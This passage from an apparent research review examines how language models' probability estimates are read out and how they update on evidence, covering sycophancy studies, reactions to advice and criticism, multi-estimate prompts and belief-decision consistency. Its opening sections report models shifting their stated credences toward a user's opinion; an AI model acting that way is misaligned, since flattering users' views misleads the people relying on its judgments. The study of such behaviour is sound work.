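Switching from one statement to five also changes how the models rank for sycophancy, although the question stays the same. GPT-4o-mini rises from fourth to first, and Mistral drops from second to fifth. Llama 3.2 3B stays third, and Claude Haiku 4.5 has the smallest shift in both cases.

The read-out can also affect whether the opinion makes a model less Bayesian. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned the 1B Llama to give the same posterior in all three conditions. In this model, the user's opinion raised the error by 0.028 with one statement but lowered it by 0.025 with the average of five and by 0.148 with the predicted frequency. The researchers mark all three effects as significant, but the first two are tiny. The contrast is larger in the original 1B model, where the opinion raised the error by 0.059 with one statement and lowered it by 0.199 with the predicted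 frequency.

### Does the opinion correct under-updating?

Atwell and colleagues attribute the mixed effects on error to whether the model over-updates or under-updates on the evidence. They report that the user's opinion increases the error when the model over-updates. If the model under-updates, the opinion can bring its posterior closer to the reference, which hides the model's poor reasoning.

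Half of this result follows from arithmetic. If the model's posterior is already above the reference, an opinion that raises it further must increase the error. With a reference of 67%, for example, a move from 72% to 80% raises the error from 5 points to 13. If the posterior starts below the reference, the error can fall or rise. A move from 55% to 64% reduces it from 12 points to 3, but a move from 55% to 85% increases it to 18. The split therefore adds little to the finding that the opinion raises posteriors.

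Across the six models and three read-outs, error in the under-updating group falls in 17 of 18 combinations. It rises only for Llama 3.2 1B with the predicted frequency. This exception fits the interpretation above, because it is also the only combination where the opinion clearly lowered the log-odds.

Noise can produce the same pattern even if the opinion has no effect. Suppose a model's posterior is 10 points below the reference in every case, and each reading is either 15 points too high or 15 points too low, with equal probability. About half of the first readings will be 5 points above the reference, and the rest will be 25 points below it. A researcher who sorts the cases by these readings will classify those with high readings as over-updating, although the model over-updates in none of them.

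Suppose the researcher takes a second reading after a remark that has no effect on the model. In both groups, half of the new readings are 5 points too high and half are 25 too low, so the root-mean-square error is 18 points. The error has risen from 5 to 18 in the "over-updating" group and fallen from 25 to 18 in the other. This is regression to the mean, since cases selected for an extreme reading tend to give a less extreme one the next time. If the model were 10 points above the reference instead of below, the same noise would lower the error in the over-updating group and raise it in the other.

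Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the problem, because the two conditions have different prompts, and irrelevant differences in wording can change a stated probability.

One result looks very much like regression. With the predicted frequency, Mistral's error in the under-updating group fell by 0.746, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. The posteriors in this group had been too low, and the opinion lowered Mistral's average posterior, so these posteriors must have risen while others fell. That would happen if Mistral often answered near 0 or 10 and didn't always pick the same end, though it could also have reacted to the opinion differently in different cases.

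Averaging five replies should weaken any regression to the mean caused by randomness in the replies. The average fall in error in the under-updating group shrank from 0.17 with one reply to 0.12 with five, but the average rise in the over-updating group grew slightly, from 0.09 to 0.11. Regression may therefore explain part of the pattern, but probably not all of it. A cleaner test would use two of the five replies to sort the cases and the other three to measure the error.

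Errors in the reference cause a different problem. The same reference applies before and after the opinion, so a case that an error puts in the wrong group stays there. If the references were too high in half of an exactly Bayesian model's cases, a small upward push from the user would seem to correct the model's credences in that half.

The split also leaves out many cases. In the first version, Atwell and colleagues compared the sizes of updates only where the model had moved in the right direction, and for most combinations of model and task, the model was likely to move in the wrong direction. The omitted cases can reverse the overall result. With the average of five, the fine-tuned Llama's error rose by 0.225 in the over-updating group and by 0.096 in the under-updating group but fell overall, so it must have fallen in the cases that belong to neither group.

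### Opposing advice, read from token probabilities

BASIL's opinions never contradict the hypothesis. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tested both supporting and contradicting advice, and read the model's confidence from token probabilities. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitude of cities. They then told it what another language model had answered and how often that model was right, from 50% to 100% of the time. The researchers had made up this adviser, so they could choose both its answer and its accuracy.

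The adviser's stated accuracy determines the likelihood ratio. Suppose Gemma gives its first answer a credence of 80%, and an adviser with a stated accuracy of 70% disagrees. The odds should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.71, a credence of 63%. If the adviser agrees, the odds should rise to 9.33, a credence of 90%. Kumaran and colleagues tracked the credence in the first answer even when the model switched, so their measurements all concern the same hypothesis, unlike those of Kim and colleagues.

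In the main comparison, the second prompt hid the model's first answer. Opposing advice moved the model 2.58 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice 1.095 times. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model greatly overweights criticism but only slightly overweights agreement. They argue that this is not simple sycophancy, which they expect would inflate the effect of both.

However, the ratios compare changes in probability, and credences near 100% have little room to rise. Suppose a model with a credence of 90% makes every update twice as large as it should be in log-odds, and the adviser is right 80% of the time. Opposing advice should lower its credence to 69% but lowers it to 36%, a drop 2.6 times as large as it should be. Supporting advice should raise it to 97.3% but raises it to 99.3%, a rise only 1.28 times as large as it should be. An overreaction that is symmetric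 in log-odds would thus look strongly asymmetric in probability. Kumaran and colleagues also plot the changes in log-odds, which is the better scale for testing the asymmetry, but their headline ratios use probabilities.

The size of the measured update also depends on the temperature. The raw token probabilities were overconfident, so the researchers divided the scores by 3.3, the value that best matched confidence to accuracy on questions without advice. This divides every observed update in log-odds by 3.3 but leaves the expected update unchanged, because that depends on the adviser's stated accuracy. If supporting advice from the 70% adviser moves the rescaled log-odds by the correct 0.85, it moves the raw log-odds by 2.80. The same model would then seem to update by about the right amount on the rescaled measure and to over-update severely on the raw one. The rescaled numbers are more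 defensible because, when the second prompt contained no advice and hid the first answer, they showed the model's average confidence staying almost exactly where it should have.

The study's strongest evidence of over-updating doesn't depend on the temperature. An adviser who is right 50% of the time on a two-way question is no better than a coin toss, so the model should ignore it. When such an adviser disagreed, Gemma switched answers more than half the time if its initial confidence was below about 77%. Without advice, it switched in only about 12% of all cases. Rescaling can shrink log-odds but cannot change their sign, so the advice did change which answer the model favoured.

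The ideal observer may even give the advice too much weight. According to the prompt, the adviser learned from exactly the same dataset, so the two models would probably share some mistakes. Agreement would then be weaker evidence than the stated accuracy implies. Disagreement should also count for less against the model's own answer, because shared training makes it rarer for one model to be right where the other is wrong. If the expected updates were smaller, the model would appear to over-update more in both directions.

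Showing the model its first answer made it seem to under-update on opposing advice instead of over-updating. Its final credence in that answer was on average 30 percentage points below the ideal observer's when the answer was hidden, but 9 points above when it was visible. The read-out was the same in both conditions. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the difference to a separate boost in credence that the model gets from seeing its own choice. When they subtract the average boost, measured without advice, the ratio for opposing advice is 2.0, which is over-updating again. The boost vanished when they told the model that the visible answer came from another model.

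This boost doesn't seem limited to token probabilities, because *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found a similar boost of up to 26% in tests with six open models and three elicitation methods.

The two studies together do not establish that over-updating appears in token probabilities but not in stated probabilities. They tested different models, and Kumaran and colleagues' adviser is another language model with a stated accuracy, while BASIL's user has no track record. BASIL also has no measurement comparable to Kumaran and colleagues' ratio for opposing advice. The closest match is between their supporting advice and BASIL's favourable opinion, but only the supporting advice has an expected update size. Kumaran and colleagues' design would make a direct comparison easy, because a researcher could ask Gemma to state the probability that its first answer is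 correct before and after the same advice. Using stated probabilities would also let the researcher include models such as OpenAI's o1-preview, which Kumaran and colleagues left out of the confidence analysis because they could not get its token probabilities.

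## One stated estimate or five weighted ones

The form of a verbal answer can change the measured update even when the question and the evidence stay the same. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that models' stated probabilities were better calibrated when the models first listed several possible answers. Jhang tested a variant in which the model gives five weighted estimates of the probability of one statement, and compared it with asking for a single estimate.

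### The items and the measure

The items come from δ-SNLI, a dataset built on captions of photographs. People wrote sentences that make a statement about the photograph more or less likely, and, as *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) explains, these sentences could not directly contradict the caption. Jhang selected 240 pairs of a caption and a statement, each with one strengthening and one weakening sentence. This made-up item has the same format:

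- Situation: A woman is kneeling in a garden with a trowel in her hand.
- Statement: The woman is planting flowers.
- Strengthening sentence: A tray of seedlings is on the ground beside her.
- Weakening sentence: A metal detector is on the ground beside her.

For the prior, the prompt gives the situation and asks how likely the statement is. For each posterior, a separate call adds one of the two sentences after the words "Here is something else you learned". One version of the prompt asks for a single percentage, and the other asks for five, with weights that sum to 1 and express how likely the model thinks each estimate is. The main analysis uses the weighted mean of the five.

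Suppose a model states 50% at first, 80% after the seedlings and 20% after the metal detector. It has moved 30 points in the expected direction both times. Jhang's measure, the average of the two movements, is half the gap between the posteriors:

movement = (80 − 20) / 2 = 30 points

Jhang chose this measure and the main tests before collecting the main data. The study covers 15 configurations, each a combination of a model and a way of running it. For example, Qwen3-8B appears twice, once run on a local computer and once through a provider. The two models that Jhang ran locally answered all 240 items, and the other 13 configurations answered 120 each.

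### Fewer extreme answers and less movement

Asking for five estimates reduced the share of extreme answers (5% or below, or 95% or above) in all 15 configurations. Movement fell in 14 of them, by 2.3 to 13.7 points. In Claude Sonnet 5.5, movement rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The table shows the three configurations Jhang tested first, with the share of updates that went in each direction.

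| Model | Estimates | Movement (points) | Expected direction | Unchanged | Wrong direction | Extreme answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | One | 20.0 | 55% | 29% | 16% | 42% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Five | 6.3 | 59% | 1% | 41% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | One | 18.6 | 66% | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | Five | 10.7 | 66% | 5% | 29% | 4% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | One | 25.3 | 83% | 8% | 9% | 25% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | Five | 22.8 | 87% | 3% | 10% | 14% |

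Jhang suggests that rounding keeps many single estimates unchanged. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) supports this. When Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B stated their confidence, over 92% of the probability on the five most likely tokens went to multiples of five. A weighted mean of five numbers is rarely exactly the same twice, so asking for five estimates should nearly eliminate unchanged answers even if the model is no more responsive.

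If that were the only effect, and the formerly unchanged answers now moved at random, half would move in the expected direction and half in the wrong one. In OLMo-2-7B, each direction would gain about 14 percentage points. Instead, the expected direction gained 4 and the wrong direction gained 24. In Qwen3-8B, the whole gain was in the wrong direction, while in gpt-6.1-sol almost all of it was in the expected direction.

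Noise explains part of this. When Jhang sent OLMo-2-7B the same five-estimate prompt twice, its answers differed by 9.5 points on average, more than the 6.3 points by which the evidence moved them. When the prompt asked for one estimate, the answers differed by 7.7 points, but the evidence moved them by 20. Asking for five estimates therefore increased the noise a little and reduced the response to evidence by two thirds, so more updates went the wrong way.

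Some of these moves may not be mistakes. In the original dataset, other people judged that about 9% of the weakening sentences strengthened the statement. One item is about whether a guitarist is practising before a concert, and the sentence meant to strengthen this claim puts the guitarist on a stage. Qwen3.5-4B lowered its estimate from 95% to 10%, which is reasonable if the concert has already begun.

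### Three results from the same five estimates

Once a model has given five estimates, the researcher still has to turn them into one number. Suppose the model gives these estimates for the garden item:

| Weight | After the seedlings | After the metal detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 85% | 15% |
| 0.30 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.15 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.10 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 80% |

The top-weighted estimates are 85% and 15%, a movement of 35 points. The weighted means are 70.5% and 29.5%, a movement of 20.5 points. The plain means are 56% and 44%, a movement of 6 points. If the model's single estimates moved by 30 points, the five-estimate format gives more movement when measured by the top-weighted estimate and less when measured by either mean.

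Jhang found this pattern in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each rule changes movement compared with the single estimate.

| Model | Plain mean | Weighted mean | Top-weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | −13.3 | −13.7 | −14.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | −10.3 | −7.9 | −4.6 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | −3.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −5.9 | −2.3 | +1.7 |
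| Gemma 4 31B | −7.0 | −2.9 | +0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.9 |

For gpt-oss-120b, the difference between the two formats is a loss under the plain mean (95% interval −8.0 to −3.8) and a gain under the top-weighted estimate (−0.2 to +3.6). The evidence for the loss is stronger, because only its interval excludes zero. The comparison was exploratory, since Jhang thought of it only after seeing the main results. The order of the three rules is more consistent. The top-weighted estimate moved most and the plain mean least in 14 of the 15 configurations, all but OLMo-2-7B.

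A single item can show a much larger reversal. In one, an older woman is using a computer, and the weakening sentence places her at a counter in an Apple store. Gemma 4 26B's top-weighted estimate fell from 75% to 15%, and its weighted mean fell from 50% to 32%. But its plain mean rose from 20% to 37%, because the model also listed less likely possibilities and the plain mean counted them as much as the model's main estimate.

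Probability theory supports using the weighted mean if each weight is the model's credence that the estimate is right. Someone who thinks a bag is equally likely to contain 90% or 10% red balls should have a credence of 50% that the next ball is red, and either estimate alone would misstate it. Some models' weights probably don't have this meaning. In less than 30% of OLMo-2-7B's replies, the weights added up to roughly 1, so it often failed to follow even the basic instruction.

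### Reasoning first, and the tokens of the stated number

Jhang also tested variants of the prompt on two smaller OpenAI models, using 30 other items. These movements average over evidence the prompt presents as fact and evidence it presents as something someone said.

| What the model writes | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 21.6 | 20.5 |
| A few sentences of reasoning, then one estimate | 19.7 | 21.2 |
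| Five estimates without weights | 18.7 | 18.3 |
| Five estimates with weights | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| Five estimates with weights, in a data format with no other text | 6.7 | 11.9 |

Most of the loss occurred when the prompt asked for weights. Without weights, the five estimates were also much closer together, so averaging them had less effect. Reasoning hardly changed how far the estimates moved, but it made the direction more reliable. With reasoning, a randomly chosen strengthening sentence raised the estimate more than a randomly chosen weakening one 92% of the time in both models (counting ties as half), up from 91% in GPT-4o-mini and 86% in GPT-4.1-mini.

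For the same replies, Jhang recorded the token probabilities at the start of each stated number and calculated their entropy, which measures how spread out they are. Entropy is 0 bits if the model is certain to write one token and 1 bit if it is equally likely to write either of two tokens. The entropy for single estimates was 0.77 bits in GPT-4o-mini and 0.65 in GPT-4.1-mini. It was 0.90 and 0.68 with reasoning, and 1.22 and 1.08 with five unweighted estimates.

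This entropy measures uncertainty about what the model will write, not the model's uncertainty about the statement. A model that is certain to write "50%" has an entropy of zero, even though it is as uncertain as possible about whether the statement is true. Copying also lowers the entropy. In about three quarters of its weighted replies, GPT-4.1-mini seems to have drafted its estimates in prose and then copied them into the final list, where the next token was almost certain. The figures above leave out these near-certain tokens.

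Token probabilities can be more useful for detecting small updates that rounding hides. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) averages over the digits a model could have written, weighted by their probabilities, and Li and colleagues do the same with the whole numbers from 0 to 100 in their coin experiments. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of writing 80 and a 40% chance of writing 85, and new evidence reverses the two probabilities. The average rises from 82 to 83, even though the model might write 80 both times.

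### Is less movement a mistake?

The dataset gives only the direction of each update, so Jhang's results could fit either under-updating or over-updating. With a single estimate, gpt-oss-120b moved 17.6 points, compared with 11.7 for the plain mean, 15.3 for the weighted mean and 19.3 for the top-weighted estimate. If the evidence justified an average movement of 18 points, the two means would show under-updating and the top-weighted estimate would show slight over-updating. If it justified 10 points, all four would show over-updating. To settle this, Jhang proposes asking people for their probabilities before and after reading the same sentences.

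A follow-up, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), tested four models on problems whose posterior can be calculated. The average error was 5.1 percentage points with a single estimate, 7.8 with five unweighted estimates and 10.5 with five weighted ones. It was 0.8 points when the model worked through the arithmetic first. These are absolute errors, so they do not show whether the models updated too little or too much.

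In these problems, the way of combining the estimates hardly mattered. The same weighted replies had an error of 10.5 points with the weighted mean and 10.6 with either the plain mean or the top-weighted estimate. Using the weights therefore reduced the error by only about 0.1 points, far less than asking for them had added. The way of combining the estimates mattered more in a small set of problems used for development, where Claude Sonnet 5.5's error was 0.9 points with the weighted mean and 5.9 with the plain mean.

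Another test in the follow-up shows the direction of the error. The model reads a description of a situation and what happened next, then estimates the probability of that outcome, which should be close to 100%. With five weighted estimates instead of one, gpt-oss-120b fell 10.7 points further short of 100%, so it under-updated more, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 came 4.2 points closer. The five-estimate format makes a full update harder to express, because the weighted mean can reach 100% only if every estimate with a positive weight is 100%.

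Less movement could also be an improvement if the model responds less to irrelevant information. Jhang asked for factual quantities after mentioning a randomly generated number, which should not affect the answers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the number and 1 means following it completely, Qwen3-8B scored 0.95 with one estimate and 0.34 with five. The five-estimate format therefore weakened this model's response to irrelevant information as well as to relevant evidence. In gpt-oss-120b, the random number's influence rose from 0.04 to 0.20, so asking for five estimates does not make every model more cautious.

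### "Someone said that"

In the original study, Jhang also presented each strengthening or weakening sentence as hearsay, replacing "Here is something else you learned" with "Someone said that". With single estimates, this reduced movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B showed no clear reduction.

Some reduction is correct, because the speaker may be wrong. Suppose that in the two-bag example, someone who is right 90% of the time reports that the ball was red. The probability of this report is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if the bag is A, and 0.18 if it is B. The credence in A should therefore rise from 50% to 82% instead of 90%, which is 32 points instead of 40, or a fifth less. In the first seven configurations Jhang tested, movement fell by roughly 5% to 25%. In the bag example, reductions of that size would be correct for speakers who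 are right about 97% to 88% of the time. The prompts don't specify the speaker's reliability, so there is no correct size of reduction to compare these results with.

More updates also went in the wrong direction in all seven of these configurations, with the share rising from 16% to 22% in OLMo-2-7B. Jhang concludes that hearsay changes the direction of some updates as well as their size. Simply giving hearsay less weight could produce part of this increase, since noise reverses small updates more easily than large ones. However, some reversals are too large to explain this way. In one item about two college football players, the weakening sentence says that the players are all ten years old. Gemma 4 26B started at 80% and fell to 0% when the prompt presented this as a fact, but rose to 100% when the prompt only reported someone saying it. The model seems to have rejected the claim as incompatible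 with college football.

"Here is something else you learned" also implies that the sentence is true, so the comparison measures the combined effect of adding that assurance and removing the speaker. Other framings might have different effects. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) compared 17 ways of expressing a claim across 16 models and found that some persuade models more consistently than others.

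### Why some stronger models lose less movement

OLMo-2-7B's credences moved 13.7 points less when it was asked for five weighted estimates instead of one. The reduction was only 2.5 points for gpt-6.1-sol, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no reduction. Stronger models may be better at producing several estimates that all reflect the evidence and at giving the less plausible ones little weight. Consistent with this explanation, the standard deviation of the estimates after an update was 18 points for OLMo-2-7B and 6 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

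But these models also differ in their developers, their training and the way Jhang ran them. Jhang accessed gpt-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.8 Flash through agent software, which adds instructions and applies sampling settings that a researcher cannot fully see. The software is probably not the whole explanation, because Gemma 4 31B, which Jhang ran without it, lost only 2.9 points.

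Size alone does not predict the loss either. Xing 4.0 29B, which is almost as large as Gemma 4 31B, lost 7.8 points. Qwen3.5-4B lost 5.2, while the larger but older Qwen2.5-7B lost 13.7. Gemini 3.8 Flash, run at two settings that differ only in reasoning effort, lost 2.5 points at low effort and 3.7 at high effort, so there is no sign that more reasoning reduces the loss.

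## Which read-out predicts what the model does

When two read-outs disagree, a researcher can check which better predicts the model's decisions. The argument for this test is that a belief should guide action.

### Reading a credence from choices

After the red ball, the model states a 75% credence that the bag is A, while a probe on its activations gives 90%. The researcher tells the model that it will lose 100 points if the bag is A, and offers full insurance for 80 points. Without insurance, its expected loss is 100 points times its credence in A, so it should buy if that credence is above 80/100 = 80%. Buying would fit the probe, and declining would fit the stated number. A price of 50 points would not separate the two, because both credences justify buying.

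One choice shows only whether the credence is above or below the threshold, but further offers, each in a fresh conversation, narrow it down. A model that buys at 74 and declines at 76 has a credence between 74% and 76%. If each new price is halfway between the highest one accepted and the lowest one refused, five choices narrow the range to about 3 percentage points, and ten narrow it to about 0.1. A model's choices vary between replies, so the researcher should repeat each offer and look for the price at which the model buys half the time.

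To measure an update, the researcher finds this switching price before and after the evidence. If the price is between 48 and 52 before the red ball and between 74 and 76 after it, the log-odds have risen by between 0.97 and 1.23 instead of 2.20. The gradient is between 0.44 and 0.56, so the model acts as if it had under-updated.

All this assumes that the model values points as instructed. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) explains that different losses combined with different credences can lead to the same choice. A model that buys insurance at 80 might have a credence of only 70% if it weights going uninsured about 1.7 times as heavily as the points imply. A constant bias of this kind cancels out of the update, but a weak response to prices does not. If the model treats the log-odds of every threshold as half their real size, the inferred update will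 be twice the true one.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder used thresholds like these on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment had the higher average outcome.

For each case, the model gave a numerical probability, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", the range containing the probability, and 13 yes-or-no decisions. One decision had no stated threshold or payoffs. The other 12 used four thresholds, each worded in three ways. For the 10% threshold, one prompt was an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10%. Another was a bet that gained nine points if the patient was ill and lost one otherwise. In the third, missing a case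 was nine times as bad as screening unnecessarily.

The researchers assumed that each case has one hidden number, that the model's stated probability scatters around it, and that the model is more likely to act when it is higher. They fitted these relationships on most of the cases. For each remaining case, they inferred the hidden number from some of the model's answers and used it to predict others. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions ordered between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

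They also predicted the other 15 answers from the stated probability alone. In the best models, this kept over 90% of the full inference's accuracy above chance. For example, if the full inference ordered 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone ordered 87%, with chance at 50%, the share kept would be 0.37/0.40, or 92.5%. The share was much lower for weak models, whose answers were also less consistent with one another.

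A strong model's verbalized probability therefore predicts its decisions well, at least when the model reasons first, as these prompts required. Smolin and Wilder did not test token-level probabilities, sampling frequencies or probes, so their result does not show that those predict decisions less well. The 90% figure also cannot rule out compression, because compression leaves the cases in the same order.

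The thresholds are better evidence about scale. Suppose a model acts on its true credence but halves the log-odds when it states a number. It will state 25% when its credence is 10%, so if it is told to act at 10%, it will seem to switch at 25%. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose switching points Smolin and Wilder plot, came closest to the instructed thresholds, which is evidence against compression of this size. But the highest threshold was 33.3%, so the experiment provides little evidence about credences such as the 90% that a red ball justifies. The weaker models' switching points also depended on the wording, and were often higher for bets.

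A further experiment shows that a model's credence can change without new evidence. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reasoned about every case five separate times, and the researchers sampled five stated probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Probabilities and decisions also generally predicted each other better when both followed the same reasoning. A comparison of read-outs should therefore take the credence and the decision from the same reasoning, or average over many samples.

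### Decisions that reveal more than the stated number

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests whether a roughly rational agent with some fixed set of preferences could hold the stated probabilities and still make the model's decisions, without assuming what those preferences are. For this to be possible, the decisions must meet two requirements. They must not help to predict the true outcome among cases with the same stated probability. They must also shift, as the stated probability rises, towards those that are better when the condition is present.

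For example, a model might state a 50% probability of heart disease for two groups of patients but diagnose it in only one group. If 70% of the diagnosed group and 30% of the other group have the disease, the decisions contain information that the stated probability lacks. Predicting 50% for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.25. Predicting 70% for diagnosed patients and 30% for the others lowers the error to 0.21, a 16% reduction.

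The study used four medical tasks with 200 cases each and five repetitions. Two tasks came from real data on heart disease and diabetes, and two from an expert's probability models of fever and crying in children. The language models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The table shows the percentage by which knowing the decision reduced the squared error.

| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
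|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4 | 9.9 | 22.4 | 14.6 |
| Crying | 6.3 | 6.9 | −3.5 | 11.1 |
| Fever | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 30.1 |

All 16 combinations failed a formal test of the first condition, but the 95% interval for the improvement was entirely above zero in only eight. The average improvement was 5% to 6% for DeepSeek R1 and both versions of GPT-5, and 15% for Llama. Nine combinations clearly met the second condition, six were inconclusive, and Llama violated it on fever.

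A failure does not prove that a model has information missing from its stated probability. The probability and the decision came from separate conversations, so each may contain its own random error. The decision can then improve the prediction simply because it is a second noisy measurement of the same belief. Averaging more stated probabilities for each case would reduce this effect.

Passing is also weak evidence, because a model that stated random probabilities and made random decisions would meet the first condition. Compressing the probabilities cannot make a model fail either condition, because the cases stay in the same order and the same groups. With unrestricted preferences, compression only changes the implied threshold for acting.

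The study also includes a check that does involve new information. It compares the stated probability of illness when the prompt omits one fact about the patient with the stated probabilities for each possible value of that fact. The average of the latter, weighted by how likely the model considers each value, should equal the probability stated without the fact, as in the martingale test. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a statistical baseline, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well here. But this check uses only stated probabilities, and it can't show whether each update has the right size.

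### Several read-outs compared with behaviour

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) come closer to ranking the read-outs in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They tested seven models in three settings: betting on forecasting questions, deciding whether to use a search tool, and keeping or changing an answer after a user disputes it. In the betting setting, each model bet on the side favoured by its own probability at most 79% of the time. The betting prompt included the market's probability, which is itself evidence, but this does not explain bets on the wrong side, because a rational bettor who moves only part of the way towards the market's probability stays on the same side of it.

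On average, token-level probabilities were the worst calibrated. Verbalized probabilities and sampling frequencies were about equally well calibrated but differed markedly in how well they matched behaviour. Pal and colleagues used verbalized probabilities only for the bets and the search tool, and sampling frequencies only for the user challenges, with just the three open models, so the difference in how well they matched behaviour could come from the tasks or the models instead of the read-outs. They did not test probes. The most direct evidence on probes is the steering experiment by Sobotka and colleagues, in which steering had a modest effect on choices in the matrix games.

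### Training statements and choices to agree

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models on 200 cases from 20 datasets. In one case, a student has passed none of nine courses. The penalty is 100 for giving unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to support a student who drops out. The model should offer support if its credence that the student will drop out is at least 100/(100 + 1,000), or 9.1%.

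Without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply. Random choices would contradict it about half the time. The stated probabilities also changed by 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation, when the prompt introduced costs, although the evidence was the same and they should not have changed. A rise of that size from 50% is 0.66 to 1.05 in log-odds, up to almost half the update that a red ball justifies. A study that measured the prior with a plain question and the posterior alongside a decision could mistake this shift for a response to evidence.

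The researchers then trained each model to repeat its own earlier probability, averaged over five replies, and to choose the action that this probability implies. Training on short answers reduced contradictions in all six models, and the improvement carried over to new subject areas. When the prompt described a kind of payoff not used in training, 16% to 43% of decisions were still contradictory. The shift in stated probabilities fell to between 2 and 12 points.

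Training on written calculations gave the most consistent decisions for familiar wordings. Three of the larger models made contradictory decisions less than 2% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% when they reasoned without this training. But with new kinds of payoff, three of the six models did worse after the training than when they reasoned without it.

Training can thus make a model's choices match the number it states by teaching it to act on that number. Yamin and colleagues chose the stated number as the target, so even if it predicts decisions after training, that does not show it was the best read-out before training. The training also does not teach the model to respond to evidence, because the evidence in each case never changes.

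### Choices before and after evidence

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* follows models through ten rounds of choosing experiments and seeing the results, whereas most of these tests compare different cases at a single point. It estimates the models' beliefs in two ways. One uses a second model to infer them from the written reasoning. The other infers them from the experiments chosen, assigning a higher credence that an ingredient belongs to the best combination the more often it appears in a batch. The two sets of beliefs correlated at 0.76, which the researchers take as confirmation that emphatic reasoning did not create the apparent overreaction to new data.

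This is the only one of these studies that uses choices to check a conclusion about how models update, but the check is a weak test of how much they update. Its formula mixes each ingredient's share of the batch with an even spread over all the options, so with 12 options and five experiments, an ingredient that appears in every experiment gets a credence of only 35%. The overreaction scores themselves come from the written reasoning. A model may also choose an experiment to learn more rather than because it expects the best result, and the models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning.

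Choices can also change when reported beliefs do not. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compared 682 changes in an agent's preferred action with six reports about the current state of its environment. At least one report switched between correct and incorrect in only 14 of these changes. The comparison is coarse, because a credence can rise from 60% to 90% while the answer stays correct, but the result is a reason not to treat every change of action as a belief update.

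A more direct experiment would find the switching price before and after evidence of known strength, then compare its change with the change in each of the four read-outs in the same open model. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) already specifies the model's preferences and uses tasks with known correct posteriors, both of which this experiment would need. The experiment would also need more than one round of evidence to detect differences in weight, because beliefs of different weight can justify the same bet.

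The read-out that best predicts decisions also may not be the one closest to Bayes' rule. A model might state 50% before the red ball and 90% after it, but pay at most 50 for insurance before and 75 after. The stated probabilities match Bayes' rule exactly, but a probe that gave 50% and then 75% would better predict what the model buys.
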